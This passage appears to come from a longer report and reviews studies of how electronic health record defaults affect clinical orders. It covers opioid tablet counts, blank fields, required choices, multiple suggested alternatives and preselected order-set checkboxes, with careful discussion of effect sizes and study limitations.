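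Bachhuber and colleagues measured the effect of a preset tablet count in a cluster randomized trial, which assigns whole sites at random. The trial included 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. The researchers matched similar sites before randomizing them. Half the sites got a default of 10 tablets for every common short-acting opioid, and the rest kept the existing EHR, where the preset number was usually 30 or the field was blank. The analysis ran from six months before the change to 18 months after it and included 21,331 patients with a new opioid prescription.

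The main measure was the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer.

| | Sites with the new default | Sites with the usual EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.3% | 28.4% |
| After | 54.1% | 36.0% |
| Rise (points) | 15.8 | 7.6 |

Without the second column, the default would seem to have raised the share by 15.8 points. But it rose by 7.6 points at sites where nothing had changed, so nearly half of the apparent effect (48 percent) was trend. The difference-in-differences is 15.8 − 7.6, or 8.2 points. After adjusting for differences between the sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues put the effect at 7.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.1 to 9.2. (It is a coincidence that the adjusted effect and the rise at the comparison sites are both 7.6.)

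Comparing only the final percentages would also have been misleading, because the sites with the new default started 9.9 points ahead and finished 18.1 points ahead. With only 36 sites, randomization can easily leave the two groups unequal at the start.

The effect on the size of the average prescription is less certain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 2.1 tablets (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.3). But the unadjusted average fell by 6.9 tablets (21%) at sites with the new default and by 10.4 (23%) at the comparison sites, so the estimated reduction depends on the statistical adjustments. A few very large prescriptions may be distorting the averages, since the median fell more with the default, from 15 tablets to 10, than without it, from 15 to 12.

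The Bronx effect of 7.6 points is well below the 23 at Penn and Yale for a few reasons. The Bronx study measured the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer, which doesn't capture increases to 10 from a smaller number. At Penn, that share rose by 17.7 points, compared with 22.7 for exactly 10 tablets. The Bronx default may also have affected the comparison group, since 26 of the 490 prescribers worked at both kinds of site. Finally, this was the only one of the three studies that used a long-running comparison group to remove the trend.

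The effect in the Bronx lasted and, if anything, grew. After the first six months, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by a further 2.0 percentage points relative to the comparison sites.

### Whether it matters if clinicians know

In the California trial, clinicians were not supposed to know that the defaults had changed. Surgeons at the University of Michigan did not notice a lasting change. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, lowered the default for teenagers and young adults having their tonsils out from 30 doses to 12, based on how much earlier patients reported using. The share of prescriptions for 12 doses rose by 46 percentage points relative to control patients.

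*Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports later interviews with 16 of the ear, nose and throat doctors affected by the change. None had noticed the new default. Ten had written prescriptions for 12 doses, and some of those ten believed they had not. This is some of the best evidence that clinicians can follow a default through inattention. It also weakens the explanation that doctors treat the default as advice in this case, since a doctor who took the number as a recommendation should remember seeing it.

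In March 2021, Johnson, Lu and colleagues lowered the default opioid prescription in a UCSF emergency department from 20 tablets to 12, after announcing the change in two emails and at two staff meetings. In *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (2024), they write that earlier researchers had kept such changes quiet partly because they worried that defaults work only when clinicians don't notice them, so an announcement would weaken the effect.

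The average prescription fell from 14.0 tablets to 12.0 (confidence interval for the reduction, 1.4 to 2.6). Multiplying the eight-tablet cut in the default by the California slope predicts a reduction of 1.5 tablets, which is within that interval, so the announcement evidently did not cancel the effect of the default. The announcement may have strengthened the effect by reminding clinicians of the guidelines, but this study cannot establish that, because no group got the lower default without the announcement and the researchers did not know how many clinicians had read or heard it. The study also had no control group, and the pandemic began during the earlier period, although the reduction remained when the researchers excluded the months before the pandemic.

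Physicians' prescriptions shrank the least, by 1.2 tablets, compared with 2.3 for nurse practitioners and 2.8 for physician assistants. But physicians had less reason to change. They had averaged 12.2 tablets before the change, almost exactly the new default, while nurse practitioners had averaged 16.5 and physician assistants 14.8. The physicians' smaller response is therefore weak evidence that more training makes clinicians less dependent on the default.

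### Refills and untreated pain

Prescribing fewer tablets is an improvement only if patients still have enough. The California trial did not track pain or return visits. Fernandez reports that its researchers considered the risk of harm to patients "very low", partly because clinicians could always enter a higher number. That option protects patients only when clinicians look at the number, and the Michigan interviews give some reason to doubt that they do.

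Opioid tablet counts can usually be cut a lot. In a study described in Michigan OPEN's *Patients Use Only a Fraction of Opioids Given After Surgery* (2018), surgical patients took only 27 percent of the opioids they were prescribed. Patients with larger prescriptions took more, about 5 extra pills for every 10 extra prescribed. Some of them presumably had more pain, but the researchers found that prescription size predicted use better than pain scores or the type of operation did. The number of pills prescribed may therefore act as a default for patients as well as prescribers.

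When patients are prescribed far more opioids than they use, a hospital can cut the default sharply without many of them noticing. At Yale, the share of patients who got a refill within 90 days stayed between 18.3 and 19.9 percent over the five years after the default fell from 30 pills to 12. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the lower default in the tonsil study, which did ask patients about pain, had no effect on emergency visits for pain and did not significantly increase refills. Chua cautioned that a larger study might have detected an increase in refills, but said many surgeons would accept somewhat more refills in return for fewer leftover opioids.

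The Bronx trial was larger. Overall, the share of patients whose doctors reordered an opioid within 30 days was 0.5 percentage points higher with the default (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 1.8). Emergency visits also hardly changed. Montefiore's records do not include prescriptions and visits elsewhere, so the true rates of both were probably higher.

The overall result obscures a worrying difference between drugs. Schedule II is the US legal category for the most tightly controlled medicines that doctors can prescribe, including oxycodone and hydrocodone. The default's effect on reorders was 4.8 percentage points higher for patients on schedule II opioids than for patients on weaker ones. Its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher, which is a large difference given that only about 2 to 3 percent of all patients in the trial had one. Its effect on the total amount of opioid prescribed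 over 30 days was also higher in the schedule II group, by the equivalent of about five small oxycodone tablets.

These figures compare two effects, so fewer reorders among patients on weaker drugs could account for some of the gap. The analysis was also exploratory, one of several ways the researchers divided the data. Still, it makes sense that patients with worse pain would get the stronger drugs and run out first. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that some of the emergency visits may have been for undertreated pain, and that hospitals should consider different defaults for stronger and weaker opioids.

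A later cut, from a much lower starting point, did produce more refills. In January 2023 a seven-hospital system lowered its default after surgery from 12 pills to 8. Coppersmith and colleagues compared 10,709 operations from the months before and after the change, and Consultant360's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* summarizes their results. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 13.5 oxycodone pills to 12.8, or 0.18 of a pill for each pill taken off the default, almost the same as in California. The refill rate rose from 23.2 to 25.5 percent.

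Only a minority of patients can have been affected, so the 2.3-point increase in refills is larger than it sounds. If the whole reduction came from surgeons who accepted 8 pills where they would previously have accepted 12, then about 18 of every 100 patients got four fewer pills, and there was roughly one extra refill for every eight of those patients. If each extra refill was about as large as an ordinary prescription, the refills also offset around 40 percent of the pills saved. The comparison had no control group, so some of the increase may have had another cause.

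A doctor can reasonably start with a small supply and prescribe more to the few who need it, so a refill is not necessarily a failure. But those patients must be able to reach a prescriber and get the drug, which may be difficult for some. Chua pointed out that young patients often get liquid opioids after a tonsillectomy, and that these are harder to find away from large hospitals. Refill rates also don't count patients who ran out and put up with the pain.

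In the seven-hospital study, women received smaller prescriptions than men but got more refills (27.5 percent against 19.9), as did non-White patients compared with White patients (26.1 percent against 23.4). These gaps suggest that the patients who already received less were more likely to need more, which a lower default for everyone would not correct. They do not show that the new default treated anyone unfairly, since they describe the whole study period and the groups may have had different operations.

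## Leaving the field blank, or offering several options

A hospital can set up its order entry software to leave a field blank so that clinicians enter their own number, to require an answer to a question before they proceed, or to show several acceptable options. Opioid prescriptions became smaller after two emergency departments removed a default of 20 tablets, but other removals had little effect, and a required question about painkillers at a San Francisco hospital system made no difference to what doctors ordered. In an experiment with written cases, doctors were more likely to depart from the existing plan when they saw several alternatives than when they saw one.

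### Taking away a default of 20 tablets

In January 2014, an emergency department at the University of Wisconsin removed its default of 20 tablets for hydrocodone and oxycodone without telling clinicians. Santistevan and colleagues compared prescriptions from the year before with those from the ten months after.

| Tablets | Default of 20 | Blank field |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 42.9% | 68.4% |
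| Exactly 20 | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| More than 20 | 7.1% | 8.8% |

The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell by 27 percentage points, slightly more than the 23-point shift that new defaults produced at Penn and Yale. The median fell from 20 tablets to 15, but 20 was still the most common number, even though clinicians now had to type it.

Santistevan and colleagues think the wider spread of quantities may mean better care. They argue that emergency doctors should all treat a heart attack in much the same way, but that pain varies in severity and duration, so a single quantity will be too much for some patients and too little for others. However, they did not measure pain, and they acknowledge that each doctor may instead have replaced the hospital's default with a personal one and prescribed that quantity to everybody. The totals would look the same, but the spread would come from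 differences between doctors rather than from their judgments about patients.

The study also had no comparison group. Opioid prescriptions fell from 152 to 107 per 1,000 adults sent home, and a blank quantity field is unlikely to have caused that drop. Something else was evidently changing, and it may also have affected the size of prescriptions.

A trauma center in Memphis removed the same default for oxycodone with acetaminophen in March 2018. Lord and colleagues examined 2,468 prescriptions from the four months before and the four months after. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4, or about 15 percent, and prescribers chose 20 tablets 65 percent less often. The response varied greatly between groups of prescribers.

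| Prescribers | Change in tablets per prescription | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency attending physicians | −4.9 | −6.5 to −3.2 |
| Emergency residents | −5.1 | −7.0 to −3.2 |
| Emergency nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.3 | −8.0 to −4.5 |
| Surgical attending physicians | −5.3 | −7.4 to −3.3 |
| Surgical residents | −0.3 | −1.9 to 1.3 |
| Surgical nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −0.2 | −1.9 to 1.6 |

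Seniority alone can't explain this, because emergency residents cut their prescriptions as much as their attendings did. Lord and colleagues doubt that 20 tablets suited surgical patients, since surgical attendings treated similar patients and cut their prescriptions by about five tablets. They suspect that the old default had shaped the habits of the surgical residents, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who kept prescribing 20 tablets after it was removed. Their explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because prescribers also received different feedback depending on their role. Like the Wisconsin study, this one had no comparison group, and opioids were getting a lot of state and national attention at the time.

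### When removing a default does little

In Montoy and colleagues' California trial, clinicians prescribed 2.0 fewer tablets when the field was blank than when it defaulted to 20 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.1), according to Healio. This comparison, like the trial's others with the default of 20, is partly between two different hospitals.

In the same report, compared with a default of 20, clinicians prescribed 2.9 fewer tablets with a default of 5, 1.2 fewer with 10 and 1.1 fewer with 15. By subtraction, a blank field led to roughly 0.9 more tablets than a default of 5, 0.8 fewer than a default of 10 and 0.9 fewer than a default of 15. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they would make sense if a default of 5 held prescriptions below what clinicians would choose on their own and the higher defaults pushed them above it.

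If so, the effect of removing a default depends on how far it was from doctors' own choices. This may explain the mixed results of earlier removals, which Bachhuber and colleagues noted when introducing their Bronx trial. They cited the Wisconsin study and one other. *Removing default dispense quantity from opioid prescriptions in the electronic medical record* (Zwank, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) looked at two opioids in one emergency department and found no clinically significant change in the number of pills after an open field replaced the default.

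Lord and colleagues discuss two removals that had little effect, including Zwank's, and attribute the results to a lower default of 15 and to doctors' greater caution after national guidelines came out in 2016. The lower default can't explain the other removal, where the preset quantity seems to have been 30 tablets. *EMR quantity autopopulation removal on hospital discharge prescribing patterns* (Villwock, Villwock and colleagues, 2019) examined that removal in 53,608 patient encounters. After the hospital removed the preset, prescriptions for fewer than 30 tablets became more common among surgical patients. Among patients who had not had an operation, prescriptions for more than 30 had been getting rarer but became more common after the removal. A default of 30 can restrain a doctor who would otherwise prescribe 40, and a blank field removes that restraint. Villwock and colleagues concluded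 that a lower default would probably reduce prescribing more than no default would.

Their results also suggest that removing a default doesn't by itself make doctors match the quantity to reported pain. In the emergency department, patients who reported the least pain tended to get the most opioids, both before and after the default was removed. Inpatients in more pain tended to get more, but the correlation was extremely weak (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). These figures don't show that the doctors were wrong, because a pain score is a crude guide to how many tablets a patient will need at home.

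### What a default saves in keystrokes

Filling in a blank field takes more work than accepting a default. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* describes two New York organizations that introduced a default of 12 pills, a three-day supply, for new prescriptions of short-acting opioids. Accepting the default took 9 clicks and keystrokes, while writing a longer prescription took 24. At one of the organizations, a network of clinics for low-income patients, the fields had previously been blank, so every opioid prescription had taken 24.

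Clinicians at the network wrote 148 prescriptions for 12 pills or fewer in the six months before the change and 147 in the six months after. The keystrokes needed for them fell by 63 percent:

148 × 24 = 3,552 before

147 × 9 = 1,323 after

These figures are estimates that the researchers extrapolated from two staff members' counts of the steps in a typical order. The total saving was also tiny. The network had 236 opioid prescribers over the four-year study, so 2,229 fewer keystrokes in half a year is about nine per prescriber. Savings like this would matter only if a hospital made them on hundreds of common orders.

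Replacing the blank field with a default did not significantly change what the network's clinicians prescribed. The share of prescriptions for 12 pills or fewer started at about 44 percent and rose by 7 percentage points beyond the existing trend (95% confidence interval −2 to 17). At the other organization, the academic practice of Weill Cornell, the share started at about 12 percent and the default raised it by 11 points. The default may have worked about equally well in both places, since the network's confidence interval includes the 11-point effect at Weill Cornell. The researchers suggest that the network had little room to improve, but more than half of its prescriptions before the change were for more than 12 pills.

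Weill Cornell's results also show that effort can't fully explain how doctors respond to defaults. After the change, about 69 percent of its prescriptions were still for more than 12 pills, although each of these took 15 more keystrokes than accepting the default. Doctors usually did the extra typing when they thought the default was too low.

### A required answer that changed nothing

Hospitals can also require doctors to make a choice. Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023) tested this at UCSF's hospitals in *A behavioral intervention to promote use of multimodal pain medication*. The hospitals wanted doctors to order more anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, and so rely less on opioids.

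The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 clinicians to one of two versions of the standard admission order set. Both listed the same anti-inflammatory drugs, with the same warnings about who should not take them. One version let clinicians skip that section, while the other required them to order one of the drugs or click to confirm that the patient had a contraindication (a medical reason not to take them) before they could finish the admission. They did not have to specify the reason.

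Over nine months and 20,085 admissions, clinicians in both groups ordered an anti-inflammatory for 22 percent of patients by the end of the first full hospital day. Pain scores and opioid prescriptions at discharge did not differ significantly either. With about 10,000 admissions in each group, the trial was large enough to detect a small effect on ordering. A before-and-after study would have been misleading, because the ordering rate rose equally in both groups from 18 percent in the previous six months.

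The clinicians' answers are hard to trust. Those who had to respond could either order an anti-inflammatory or confirm a contraindication, and they ordered no anti-inflammatory for about 78 percent of patients. Yet the researchers found a recorded contraindication for only about 27 percent. Even if all of those patients went without the drug, clinicians apparently confirmed a contraindication for about 70 percent of the patients without one on record. Some of these patients probably had a good reason to avoid the drugs, because the on-screen warnings covered heart failure and blood thinners, which the records search did not. But doctors who simply preferred to wait a day after surgery had no accurate option to select.

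Bongiovanni and colleagues suggest that surgeons may have wanted to wait, and that residents may not have felt free to choose. UCSF dropped the requirement after the trial, partly to spare clinicians the extra click.

Required questions can work better when they remind busy clinicians of something they might forget. Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*, studied a cancer screening prompt sent to medical assistants at 25 primary care practices. Doctors then ordered more breast and colorectal screening tests than those in a comparison group of practices, but the prompt did not significantly increase the number of patients who completed a test within a year. At UCSF, by contrast, even the clinicians who could skip the question were shown the drugs, so forgetting was probably not the main obstacle.

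### One alternative or several

Researchers used to think that offering doctors more options would make them more likely to keep the existing plan. The idea came from an experiment that Redelmeier and Shafir published in 1995. In the main result, quoted by Collins (2025) in *More options, more action*, 72 percent of family doctors prescribed a drug for a patient with osteoarthritis when they had one drug to consider, but only 53 percent did when they had two. Redelmeier and Shafir argued that some doctors prescribed neither drug because choosing between them was difficult.

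Collins is also an author of a larger experiment that found the opposite. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, recruited 402 US primary care doctors through an online survey panel. Each doctor judged two written cases:

- **Hip pain.** The existing plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon without trying another drug. The alternative was to make the referral and also start an anti-inflammatory. Doctors saw either one such drug or two.
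- **Back pain.** The patient asked for three more days of oxycodone. When the doctor began the order, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory instead. Doctors saw one, two, three or four of these drugs.

The researchers randomly assigned 200 doctors to see one alternative in both cases and 202 to see two or more. They drew the drugs at random from a longer list of similar ones. They told doctors to assume that the options cost the same and that there was no single right answer.

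| Case | Chose an alternative when shown one | Chose an alternative when shown two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% |

Altinger and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing an alternative were 1.9 times as high when doctors saw two or more alternatives (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3), after adjusting for each doctor judging two cases. Showing more than two made no clear difference. In the back pain case, 55.2 percent of doctors chose an anti-inflammatory when they saw two alternatives, 58.8 percent when they saw three and 55.2 percent when they saw four. Each of these groups had only 67 or 68 doctors, so the trial could have missed a change of 10 percentage points in either direction.

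Careless answers could produce a similar pattern, because a random click is more likely to land on an alternative when the list is longer. If every doctor had clicked at random, the share choosing an alternative would have risen by 17 percentage points, from half with one alternative on offer to two-thirds with two. The actual rise in the back pain case was 25 points, so random clicking probably doesn't explain all of it. The researchers also excluded 49 people who had rushed or had failed attention checks.

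A longer list is also more likely to include a drug the doctor already likes, even when the drugs are drawn at random. But if that were the main cause, three or four options should have done better than two. Altinger and colleagues suggest instead that doctors mentally sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else. When anti-inflammatories filled most of the list, they stood out more and may have looked like the recommended treatment.

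In the trial, women made up 58 percent of the doctors who saw one alternative but 41 percent of those who saw more. This gap is bigger than random assignment usually leaves, and the analysis did not adjust for it. The researchers also say they found no evidence of status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an existing plan, but they showed only that extra options did not strengthen it. In the back pain case, nearly 70 percent of doctors who saw a single alternative kept the opioid.

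It is also unclear why the hip case, an updated version of the 1995 one, gave the opposite result. Altinger and colleagues attribute the difference to their more careful design or doctors' greater familiarity with hip osteoarthritis. They also note that Roswarski and Murray failed to reproduce the original finding in 2006.

Doctors may choose differently in practice than they did in these written cases. They had no patient asking for oxycodone and no other patients waiting, and their answers could not harm anyone. They were also paid to read the options, whereas a doctor in a clinic may close an alert without reading it. Both cases concerned painful joints or backs, and the researchers wrote them so that either course would be reasonable. An extra suggestion would probably matter less where doctors have a firm view. Altinger and colleagues recommend testing the design in real clinics.

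### What an order reveals about the doctor's judgment

The designs differ in how much work they require, how strongly they steer prescribing, and what a hospital can learn from the resulting orders.

| Design | Work for the clinician | How far it steers | What the order reveals about her judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled value | Very little if she accepts it | Toward one value | Little if she left the value alone |
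| Blank field | Deciding on a value and typing it | Not toward any value on the screen, though old habits may persist | The value she chose, but not whether she fitted it to the patient |
| Required answer | At least one more click each time | Little at UCSF, where both groups saw the same drugs | Her decision, but her reason only if the true one is among the answers |
| Several suggestions | Reading and comparing them | Toward the kind of treatment that fills the list | Which suggestion she prefers, but not what she would have done without them |

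Of these, a blank field is the most useful for finding out what doctors would do without a default. A hospital that plans to set a default could first leave the field blank for a few weeks, as the California researchers did, and see what its doctors enter. It would then know whether the default was likely to raise or lower prescriptions, and for roughly how many patients. A few weeks may not be long enough if the hospital already has a default. The surgical residents in Memphis were still prescribing about as many tablets as before in the four months after their default disappeared.

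## Checked and unchecked boxes in order sets

A checkbox always has a default, unlike a field for the number of tablets, which can start blank. When hospitals have changed which orders are preselected in an order set, ordering rates have changed by 35 to 58 percentage points, before adjustment for other causes.

### Blood tests after a transfusion

At Penn State's Hershey Medical Center, a teaching hospital with about 550 beds, doctors order transfusions through order sets that also list a follow-up blood test. For platelets, which help blood clot, the test is a platelet count. For red cells, it is a hematocrit, which measures how much of the blood consists of red cells. Both boxes were unchecked at the start of 2012. That spring the hospital checked both so that doctors would monitor the results of transfusions more closely. About three months later, it unchecked the platelet box and left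 the hematocrit box checked.

In *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets*, Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2015) counted how often a transfusion order included the follow-up test.

| Test | Box unchecked | Box checked | Box unchecked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 7.0% (91 of 1,312) | 59.4% (746 of 1,256) | 7.5% (54 of 717) |
| Hematocrit | 8.3% (266 of 3,197) | 57.5% (2,521 of 4,381) | Box stayed checked |

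The follower share is 52 percent for the platelet count, whichever unchecked period we use, and 49 percent for the hematocrit.

The return to 7.5 percent makes this the clearest demonstration of a default's effect in order entry. Another cause, such as sicker patients or a new enthusiasm for monitoring, could explain both the rise and the fall only if it began when the hospital checked the box and ended when the hospital unchecked it. Official advice about the tests did not change during the study. New residents could more plausibly explain the fall, because the hospital unchecked the platelet box in July, around the time that US hospitals take in new trainees. But the same residents were ordering hematocrits, and the hematocrit rate could not have averaged 57.5 percent for the rest of the year if it had also collapsed in July.

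According to Olson and colleagues, the hospital reversed the change after clinicians complained. The extra platelet counts meant drawing more blood through central lines, which are tubes into a large vein, and the clinicians feared this would cause infections, especially in cancer patients. Nobody had considered this risk when checking the box. The worry alone might have discouraged some orders, but then we would expect the ordering rate to end up below where it started. The hospital did not plan the reversal as an experiment, although *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of such studies, describes it as a deliberate check on the first result.

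Doctors also showed no visible habit of ordering the test after three months of ordering it for most patients. In Memphis, by contrast, surgical residents kept prescribing 20 opioid tablets after the preset of 20 was removed. One possible reason is that a doctor has to enter a number of tablets and may enter the familiar one, but can leave a box unchecked without thinking about it.

The figures overstate how many extra tests patients had. Olson and colleagues counted a test only if the doctor ordered it through the same order set within five minutes of the transfusion. Many hospital patients have routine blood counts anyway, so some of the 93 percent without a platelet count in the order set probably got one from the next morning's blood draw. Still, the complaints about central lines suggest at least some of the tests were extra.

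### Heart monitoring in Boston

In 2017, Brigham and Women's Hospital made the opposite change. It unchecked telemetry, the continuous monitoring of heart rhythm, in the version of the admission order set that residents used for general medicine patients. In a study of 1,163 patients, doctors ordered telemetry for 79.1 percent in the eight and a half months before the change and 21.3 percent in the seven and a half months after it, a follower share of 58 percent.

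The change was immediate. *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering*, an early report on the first 60 days, found that telemetry ordering fell from 76 to 23 percent. The rate over the longer period was about the same, so doctors did not gradually go back to checking the box.

The researchers also followed two order sets that the hospital had not altered, one with telemetry preselected and one without. Telemetry orders did not change significantly in either. The preselected one is the better comparison because ordering there presumably had more room to fall. If the hospital's doctors had been becoming less inclined to order telemetry in general, they should have begun to uncheck it there too.

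### Daily imaging during palliative radiotherapy

Trainees entered most of the orders at Hershey, and Olson and colleagues suggest that doctors with more settled habits might question a default more often. A trial at Penn, led by Sonam Sharma, instead tested a default on 21 radiation oncologists at one university practice and four community practices.

Before a radiation session, an X-ray or CT scan can help position the patient precisely. Doctors often order this imaging daily when they are trying to cure a cancer. In palliative radiotherapy, which aims to relieve pain and other symptoms, guidelines describe daily imaging as unnecessary because it has little benefit. It also lengthens each visit for patients who are already in distress. The researchers added a default order that specified no daily imaging, which doctors could change to another frequency.

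The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports the results for 1,188 courses of treatment. The researchers counted a course as having daily imaging if the patient had imaging at 80 percent or more of the sessions. The share of courses with daily imaging was 68.2 percent without the default and 32.4 percent with it, a drop of about 36 percentage points. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 18.8 percentage points.

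The large gap between the raw and adjusted figures suggests that daily imaging may have been getting rarer anyway, which would inflate the raw difference in a stepped-wedge trial like this one. The researchers also had little evidence to separate the default's effect from such a trend, since the university practice switched first and the community practices followed. Their separate estimates, reductions of 22.3 points at the university practice and 27.5 points at the community practices, are both larger than the combined figure, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The default probably determined between a fifth and a third of the decisions.

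That is less than at Hershey or Brigham, but it is weak evidence that specialists resist defaults better than residents do, because the other two hospitals' figures have no comparable adjustment and the orders were different. The oncologists kept daily imaging for about a third of courses despite the guidelines and the default, so they evidently valued it for some patients. But they had been ordering it for two-thirds of courses against the guidelines, and many stopped once it took an extra step. Penn has since adopted the default in all its radiation oncology practices, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Default Options to Decrease Unnecessary Imaging*.

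### Checking only the recommended tests

An order set can start with all, some, or none of its boxes checked. Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013), in *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, asked 72 clinicians at a children's hospital in the Midwest to write admission orders for six invented patients. Each clinician admitted two patients with no laboratory tests checked, two with all of them checked, and two with only the tests that pediatric experts recommended checked. The researchers varied the order of the patients and designs so that practice or fatigue would not favor one design.

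When every box was prechecked, clinicians ordered more tests, and each admission cost over $70 more than with either of the other designs. When only the recommended tests were prechecked, clinicians ordered more of those tests than from an unchecked list (p = 0.03), but about the same number of tests in total (p = 0.97).

If the total stayed the same while orders for the recommended tests increased, clinicians must have ordered fewer of the others. Suppose experts recommend five of the 20 tests on a list. From an unchecked list, a doctor might pick three of the five and four others, for a total of seven. If the five are already checked, she might keep them all and add only two others, which also makes seven.

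A clinician might add fewer unchecked tests when others are preselected, for at least two reasons. She may read the check marks as expert advice and conclude that the unchecked tests matter less. Or she may have a rough idea of how much testing an admission needs and stop when the order looks complete. Neither would limit her ordering when every box is checked. She then can't tell from the check marks which tests are important, and she has to uncheck each test she doesn't want.

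The experiment measured agreement with experts, not patient outcomes. The benefit reported in Probst's 2011 dissertation on the project, *The effects of selection defaults on the ordering practices of clinicians*, was an increase in orders for tests that expert physicians had rated "Very Relevant". The design would also be harder to apply in a real hospital, which has to decide which boxes to check for everyone admitted with a given condition before anyone has seen the patient. A test that most of these patients need may be pointless for some.

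### Unchecking an order or taking it off the list

An unchecked test still appears on the screen, where the doctor can order it with one click. That alone may encourage her to order it. In *Coagulation test understanding and ordering by medical trainees*, Gabarin, Trinkaus and colleagues (2022) surveyed 50 residents and medical students in Toronto. 86 percent agreed that they were more likely to order a test if an order set listed it, and 40 percent said they would feel uncomfortable leaving out a listed test. These are opinions about their own behavior, but they suggest that trainees see a listed test as something a competent doctor would order. If the hospital removes the test from the list, the doctor has to think of it and search for it.

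Martins, Teixeira and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, changed a menu of basic tests in the software used by family doctors in Porto, Portugal. Doctors could double-click a single test to order it, or the menu's title to order the whole set. Martins and colleagues suspected that doctors often used this menu for patients who wanted a routine check-up. They removed five tests that are not recommended for routine screening and added five others that are useful for some groups or commonly ordered with them. Doctors could still find the removed tests by typing their names.

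The researchers randomly assigned the new menu to five of nine computer servers, used by 58 doctors. The other four, used by 59 doctors, kept the old menu. The table shows how many times doctors ordered each removed test per 100 consultations, in the six months before the change and the eight months after.

| Removed test | New menu: before | New menu: after | Old menu: before | Old menu: after |
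|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serum protein electrophoresis (types of protein in the blood) | 4.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Sedimentation rate (a general sign of inflammation) | 7.1 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Uric acid | 11.2 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Chest X-ray | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Electrocardiogram (a brief heart tracing) | 6.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| All five | 31.3 | 13.9 | 33.8 | 30.3 |

The total fell by 17.4 tests per 100 consultations with the new menu and by 3.5 with the old one, so the difference-in-differences is about 14.

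The effect varied by test. Orders for protein electrophoresis fell almost to zero, while orders for electrocardiograms fell about as much as they did among doctors who still had the old menu. This is probably because doctors usually order an electrocardiogram for a particular reason, such as chest pain, and will search for it if they don't see it. They seem to have ordered protein electrophoresis mainly because it was on the menu.

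Adding tests to the menu changed ordering much less than removing them did. Of the five added tests, only the one for hidden blood in stool, which screens for bowel cancer, was ordered significantly more often, rising from 4.9 to 6.3 per 100 consultations. The other four included two blood fat tests, HDL cholesterol and triglycerides. Doctors had already been finding the tests they wanted when those tests weren't on the basic menu. They had ordered triglycerides 17.4 times per 100 consultations before it was added, almost as often as total cholesterol, which was already on the menu.

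The new software also marked tests with green, yellow or red dots to show whether a US expert panel recommended them for screening. Doctors who saw the dots ordered 9.8 red-marked tests per 100 consultations, compared with 11.8 in the comparison group, but they had also ordered fewer before the dots appeared. Orders for green-marked tests did not increase. Doctors could ignore the dots, but the shorter menu meant they had to search for any test it left out.

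The trial randomized only nine servers, and the researchers could not get figures for individual doctors, so they could not adjust for the tendency of colleagues on the same server to practice alike. The trial's statistics are therefore probably less precise than they look, although a fall of more than half is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers counted tests but did not examine patients' records, so some of the tests that were no longer ordered may have been needed.

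In April 2009, an intensive care unit in Bristol, England, removed an item with a greater potential for harm, hydroxyethyl starch, from a template in its prescribing software. Starch is a fluid that supports the circulation. The template contained common drugs and fluids that the admitting doctor could add to a patient's chart, leaving out any she didn't want. After the change, doctors who wanted starch had to find it elsewhere in the system.

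After starch, which had been preselected, was removed as an option, the average amount given fell from 480 to 21 milliliters per patient, according to *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013). A later analysis of 6,199 patients, which used a longer period before the change, found a fall from 630 to 20 milliliters. The share of patients who received any starch fell from 54.1 to 3.1 percent. Because the option was removed rather than left unchecked, we can't tell how much unchecking it would have reduced use.

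The template also worked differently from the transfusion order sets at Hershey. Signing it put starch on the chart as one of three fluids to use if needed, and a clinician later had to choose it. The default determined which fluids were ready when a patient needed one quickly, and it did not depend on a doctor overlooking a checked box.

Before the template change, the unit's senior doctors had given several talks on the possible harms of starch, and its staff had discussed the research, but neither led to a lasting drop in use. Use fell after a major study reported harm in January 2008, but soon rose again. Two large randomized trials found more kidney failure with starch than with simpler fluids, but they appeared well after the template change, so they can't explain the drop in use that followed it. However, the study of that change had no other intensive care unit for comparison.

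The same unit had similar success using the template to increase prescribing. Its guidelines called for an antiseptic mouthwash four times a day for every patient on a ventilator, but doctors prescribed it for only 55.3 percent of them. After the unit added the mouthwash to the template in January 2010, doctors prescribed it for 90.4 percent.

### What a swing of 50 points implies

As with generic drugs, the ordering rates can't show whether the doctors who followed the default thought the choice hardly mattered or never looked at it. Not looking is riskier for patients, because those doctors would have signed a dangerous order that they probably would have stopped if they had looked.

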